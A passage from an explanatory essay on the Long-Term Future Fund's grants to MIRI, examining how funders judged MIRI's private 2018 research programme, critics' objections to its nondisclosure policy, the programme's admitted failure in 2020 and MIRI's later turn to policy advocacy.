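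The argument also depends on the organisation being able to turn additional money into additional work. MIRI had well over a year of reserves and was behind schedule on hiring, so it might have saved much of a larger grant, however good its research was. Habryka wrote that he was "confused about the marginal value of giving MIRI more money" and would think about it more before the next round.

MIRI received nothing in the next two rounds, in August and November 2019. Its fundraiser that winter raised USD 601,120 against a goal of USD 1 million. MIRI suggested eight possible reasons, including that some donors saw diminishing returns in giving to an organisation that had grown so much. It began 2020 with reserves of 1.2 to 1.4 years, slightly less than before. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020) records that the committee then gave MIRI USD 100,000 for general support. Helen Toner,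 who wrote the explanation, justified the grant by the quality of MIRI's work and did not discuss its budget. MIRI announced the grant together with USD 7.7 million over two years from Open Philanthropy, the largest grant MIRI had received up to that time.

Those four grants add up to USD 678,994, which matches the LTFF's total in MIRI's *Top Contributors* as of November 2021. By April 2026 the listed total had risen to USD 788,994. MIRI did not itemise the additional USD 110,000, which could be a later grant or matching funds, since its totals include both. According to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*, the LTFF has stopped taking applications and donations, so it will make no more grants to MIRI.

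## Judging research that MIRI did not publish

A grant does little good if the research is poor, however much the recipient needs the money. When the committee called MIRI's research "one promising approach", MIRI had just announced that it would keep most of its results private. The committee had to rely on a general description of the new programme, MIRI's older papers and what its members knew about the people at MIRI.

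### What the grant was to support

Nate Soares (2018), MIRI's executive director, and several colleagues described the new research directions in the update of 22 November. Soares presented them as another way of pursuing deconfusion, MIRI's word for making it possible to think about a topic without talking nonsense. His example was infinity. A ten-year-old may wonder how eight plus infinity can still be infinity, and what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. Later mathematicians found concepts that made sense of infinity, which students can now learn.

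Soares thought that people were still confused about AI in the same way. He admitted that if he tried to say precisely what it means to optimise for a goal, or to aim an AI system at one, he might talk nonsense too. This worried him because most modern AI is trained by gradient descent, in which a program makes many small changes to the numbers inside a model, each intended to reduce the model's errors a little. Nobody designs the inner workings that result, and the system may end up pursuing something other than the goal it was trained for. Soares compared this with evolution, which selected for genes that spread, yet produced people who like ice cream and use birth control.

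The new directions had three themes. MIRI wanted new foundations for optimisation, as broadly applicable as gradient descent but designed from the start to let people understand and direct the result. It also hoped to make parts of cognition transparent enough for a person to follow, without simply going back to the hand-written rules of early AI. The third theme was experiments on deeper alignment problems than researchers had so far built into computer environments.

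MIRI's researchers built software to test their intuitions, and tools that let them repeat such tests quickly. They wrote much of this code in Haskell, which suits a mathematical way of reasoning about programs. Soares gave no technical details. He expected most outsiders to see the work as only of academic interest, and said its algorithms would not soon be sorting pictures of cats. For the moment, people would have to recognise progress mainly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from working demonstrations. Even a funder who had read everything would have had no simple way to check whether the research was going well.

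### The nondisclosure policy and its costs

Under MIRI's new "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, most results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety.

One reason for the policy was that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares illustrated this with two pieces of mathematics. One was interval arithmetic, which calculates with a lower and an upper bound to keep track of the small errors that computers introduce by rounding. Given a number between 2 and 2.1, it would return a square root between about 1.41 and 1.45. This makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster, so whoever discovers it can safely share it with everyone.

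Unlike interval arithmetic, probability theory was central to the discovery of machine learning, though it does not on its own let anyone build a program that recognises cats. MIRI should spread its insights as widely as possible if they were like interval arithmetic, but publishing them might do harm if they were more like probability theory. Soares thought it very difficult to tell in advance what an insight would lead to, so he favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time. He conceded that the danger would be smaller if existing methods were already close to producing AI with human-level general abilities, because MIRI's ideas would then have little time to influence the field, but MIRI's staff disagreed about how close those methods were.

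The other main reasons were about speed. Soares reported that researchers shied away from promising ideas when they had not yet worked out whether the ideas might be dangerous. They said they could think more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussions private. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders also took time, and he doubted that outsiders gained much from it. The evidence for freer thinking was the researchers' own reports, but the effect is plausible. In the LessWrong comments on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), Davidmanheim recognised the problem from biosecurity, where open discussion of how to prevent an attack may give bad actors ideas.

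Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess recruits, would get less feedback from other scientists, and would do less to speed up their work. Donors would also find it harder to tell whether the research deserved support. He planned to offset some of the damage to recruitment, but expected MIRI to bear the full loss of funding. These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier. It seemed workable now partly because money had become less of a constraint.

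Commenters raised several of the same drawbacks. TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on related problems, feared duplicating work that MIRI had done in private. Donald Hobson pointed out that future researchers would have less to learn from. Ben Pace thought the policy was sensible for making research progress but very bad for building the field of AI alignment.

### Four ways to judge research without reading it

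On 20 December, three weeks after the grant, a reader asked the committee how it would evaluate research that an organisation did not share. A member replied that the committee would not usually have access to such work, though a member might hear about some of it in private conversation. So far, the committee had judged organisations by the quality of their past research and their team. It might also consider the general direction of private research. If a decision depended on the content of that research, the committee would probably ask the organisation to disclose it.

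This answer is the best evidence of how the committee judged MIRI in November, because "so far" would include the committee's first round. But one member gave it afterwards, and was speaking about organisations in general.

**Past research.** Anyone can read MIRI's many published ideas, including logical induction, the result on mathematical probabilities that had impressed Habryka. Soares told readers that anyone unexcited by MIRI's past work would probably not be excited by the new programme, which suggests that the old papers were a fair guide to its style. But a good record in mathematics is weaker evidence about a programme that depends on engineering, and the record gets older every year that new results stay private. Experts also disagreed about how good the record was. In a later discussion, one commenter recalled that Open Philanthropy had thought poorly of MIRI's work before the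 logical induction paper and had made a substantial donation after it.

Judging the team makes sense when nobody can predict where research will lead, because able people can abandon a bad idea and find a better one. It also lets a funder use private knowledge that donors lack, such as Fallshaw's. But the funder may treat the team's honesty or intelligence as evidence that they are right. Habryka's trust in the core staff rested partly on their integrity, but honest researchers can still spend years on an approach that does not work. MIRI was also hiring engineers for the new programme, and its earlier achievements were little evidence of their ability.

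Soares's outline gave readers enough detail to dispute the general direction of the research. One commenter, Charlie Steiner, doubted that any alternative to neural networks could avoid being complicated, since recognising a cat is a complicated task. Another, John Maxwell, argued that MIRI was confusing itself by using "optimization" to mean both finding the best value of a mathematical function and an agent changing the world to suit its preferences.

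An outline, however, mostly describes the aims of the research. Soares acknowledged that there were many "shallow, foolish, or otherwise doomed" ways to look for new foundations, and said MIRI believed its own had a chance. A funder could agree with the aim and still not know whether MIRI had found one of the better ways. The committee member's own example added little detail: the field needed deconfusion, private research might be the right way to get it, and MIRI was one of the most competent organisations to do it.

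**Asking to see the work** is the only one of these methods that would have given the committee direct evidence about the new programme. But MIRI was not obliged to agree, and a grant of USD 40,000 gave the committee little leverage. The committee would have learned almost nothing from a refusal, because MIRI would have refused most people whether the work was good or bad. If MIRI had agreed, the committee would still have needed someone able to judge highly abstract research, and donors would have had to trust the committee's judgement. The committee has never said that it asked MIRI for access before the November grant.

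### Larks's objection

The reader's question in December linked to a long discussion of this problem, almost certainly by Larks, who had criticised the design of EA Funds in 2017. Larks reviewed AI safety charities every year and compared their research with their budgets. In the 2018 review, Larks wrote that MIRI had published "essentially nothing" that year, apart from a few items such as a series of posts on Agent Foundations.

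Larks accepted that some research should stay secret, and that donors who insisted on reading everything would reward people for releasing dangerous ideas. But donors who funded anyone claiming to have important secrets would attract charlatans. Outsiders could not distinguish an organisation doing valuable secret research from one that published nothing because it had found nothing worth publishing, because its staff enjoyed believing that they had exciting secrets, or because it was doing something wrong.

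Larks was sympathetic to MIRI, having been a summer fellow there, and still had friends there. Larks had donated for many years because MIRI's work seemed groundbreaking and hard to replace, but decided not to in 2018, mainly because of the lack of disclosure and partly because MIRI already had a large budget and large reserves. Soares had predicted that MIRI would lose some support over the nondisclosure policy, as it did with Larks. Most donors gave anyway, and the fundraiser that MIRI opened four days after announcing the policy passed its main target (MIRI 2018).

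Larks considered some remedies in 2018. Major donors could read the private work and vouch for it to smaller ones, but if MIRI had such an arrangement, it had not disclosed it. Employees might also leak evidence of wrongdoing while protecting dangerous ideas. This would help expose fraud, but not an honest team that was fooling itself.

Larks repeated the main argument in the 2019 review and addressed the obvious reply that MIRI's researchers seemed intelligent, which suggested that they at least believed in their work. Larks pointed out that talented, reclusive teams had often spent years on pointless projects. Larks also thought academic philosophers had shown that year that MIRI's researchers misunderstood some of the work they criticised, although the philosophers' own attacks on MIRI's decision theory mostly failed. MIRI's secrecy had probably made the researchers' isolation worse.

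In the discussion of the 2019 review, one commenter was not worried that MIRI would abuse its secrecy and expected its daily work to stay much the same. The commenter had failed for years to understand MIRI's earlier research, until two MIRI researchers found a clear way to explain it. The commenter thought most of the effort spent trying to understand it before then had been wasted. Even when the work was public, outsiders had done little to check it. A few engaged with it seriously, but two of the best mainly said that they did not see why it would succeed.

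This is a good argument that MIRI's donors lost less than Larks supposed. It is less reassuring about the research, because it suggests that hardly anyone outside MIRI had been able to find its mistakes even before 2018. The same commenter thought secrecy was bad for public debate and still wanted MIRI to publish a few clear results. One was the solution to the original tiling problem. Soares had mentioned it in 2018 and promised a paper soon, "or, at least, eventually".

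A researcher whose work MIRI funded suggested instead that donors could judge an organisation by its public output alone and treat the private work as an overhead, like management costs. An organisation that published enough would still be worth supporting. This rule is workable for a cautious donor, but a donor who followed it would have given MIRI no credit for the new research directions, which the committee had said MIRI was seeking money to pursue.

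Larks also planned to pay individual researchers for useful work they had already done. Habryka told donors in December 2018 that he was open to such rewards, since a project is much easier to judge once it is finished. Funders who pay this way do not have to trust a plan, but they cannot reward results that stay private permanently.

### The verdict of 2020

In December 2019, MIRI reported that it had made steady progress on the new directions but was disappointed with the concrete results. Larks gave this little weight, arguing that such reports mostly reflect how much an organisation likes to sell itself. The committee gave MIRI another grant in April 2020.

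A year after the first warning, MIRI (2020) announced that the new directions had made only limited progress and that its senior staff had become more pessimistic about them. Soares wrote that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI's cofounder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. It was moving too slowly, given how soon they thought powerful AI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others moved on to new experiments. Soares and many others still had some hope for the underlying theory.

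MIRI's announcement is poor evidence for the worst of Larks's explanations, that it was deceiving its donors, because a deceptive organisation would have had little reason to announce its own failure. However, MIRI risked little by being frank, since it had already received more than USD 6 million that year and was not holding a winter fundraiser. The announcement fits much better with one of Larks's milder suggestions, that an honest team had found little worth publishing, though outsiders still cannot tell what the private work contained.

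The failure alone does not show that the committee chose badly in 2018. Ambitious research often fails, and a funder can be right to back it if success would be valuable enough. Access to the unpublished research might not have changed the decision. Soares and his colleagues had seen all of the work, and in November 2018 none of them expected it to fail soon. An independent expert might have been more sceptical, but the committee would have had to find one.

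Soares was unsure why the project had failed, and what the failure shows about the committee's methods depends on the cause. If MIRI carried out a good idea badly, judging by the quality of the team was misleading. If the theory was flawed, the committee was wrong to find the direction promising, and outside critics might have caught the flaw sooner had MIRI published more. If the problem was too hard, the grant could still have been a reasonable bet. MIRI has not published enough detail for anyone to tell which explanation is correct.

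### From research to public warnings

In 2018 Soares had insisted that MIRI's aim was research and that others were better placed to do outreach. By early 2024 MIRI had nearly reversed this. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, said it would probably prioritize policy and communications over research from then on. MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, and politicians and the public had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. One staff member disagreed in a footnote, arguing that MIRI had more to contribute through research in the longer run.

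MIRI (2025) said that its communications and governance teams did its main work, with only a small amount of technical alignment research continuing in-house. In *Announcing* (2026), a June newsletter, MIRI's staff called for a global halt to the development of the most advanced AI. That year, a USD 10 million donation from Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook, helped roughly triple MIRI's reserves, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).
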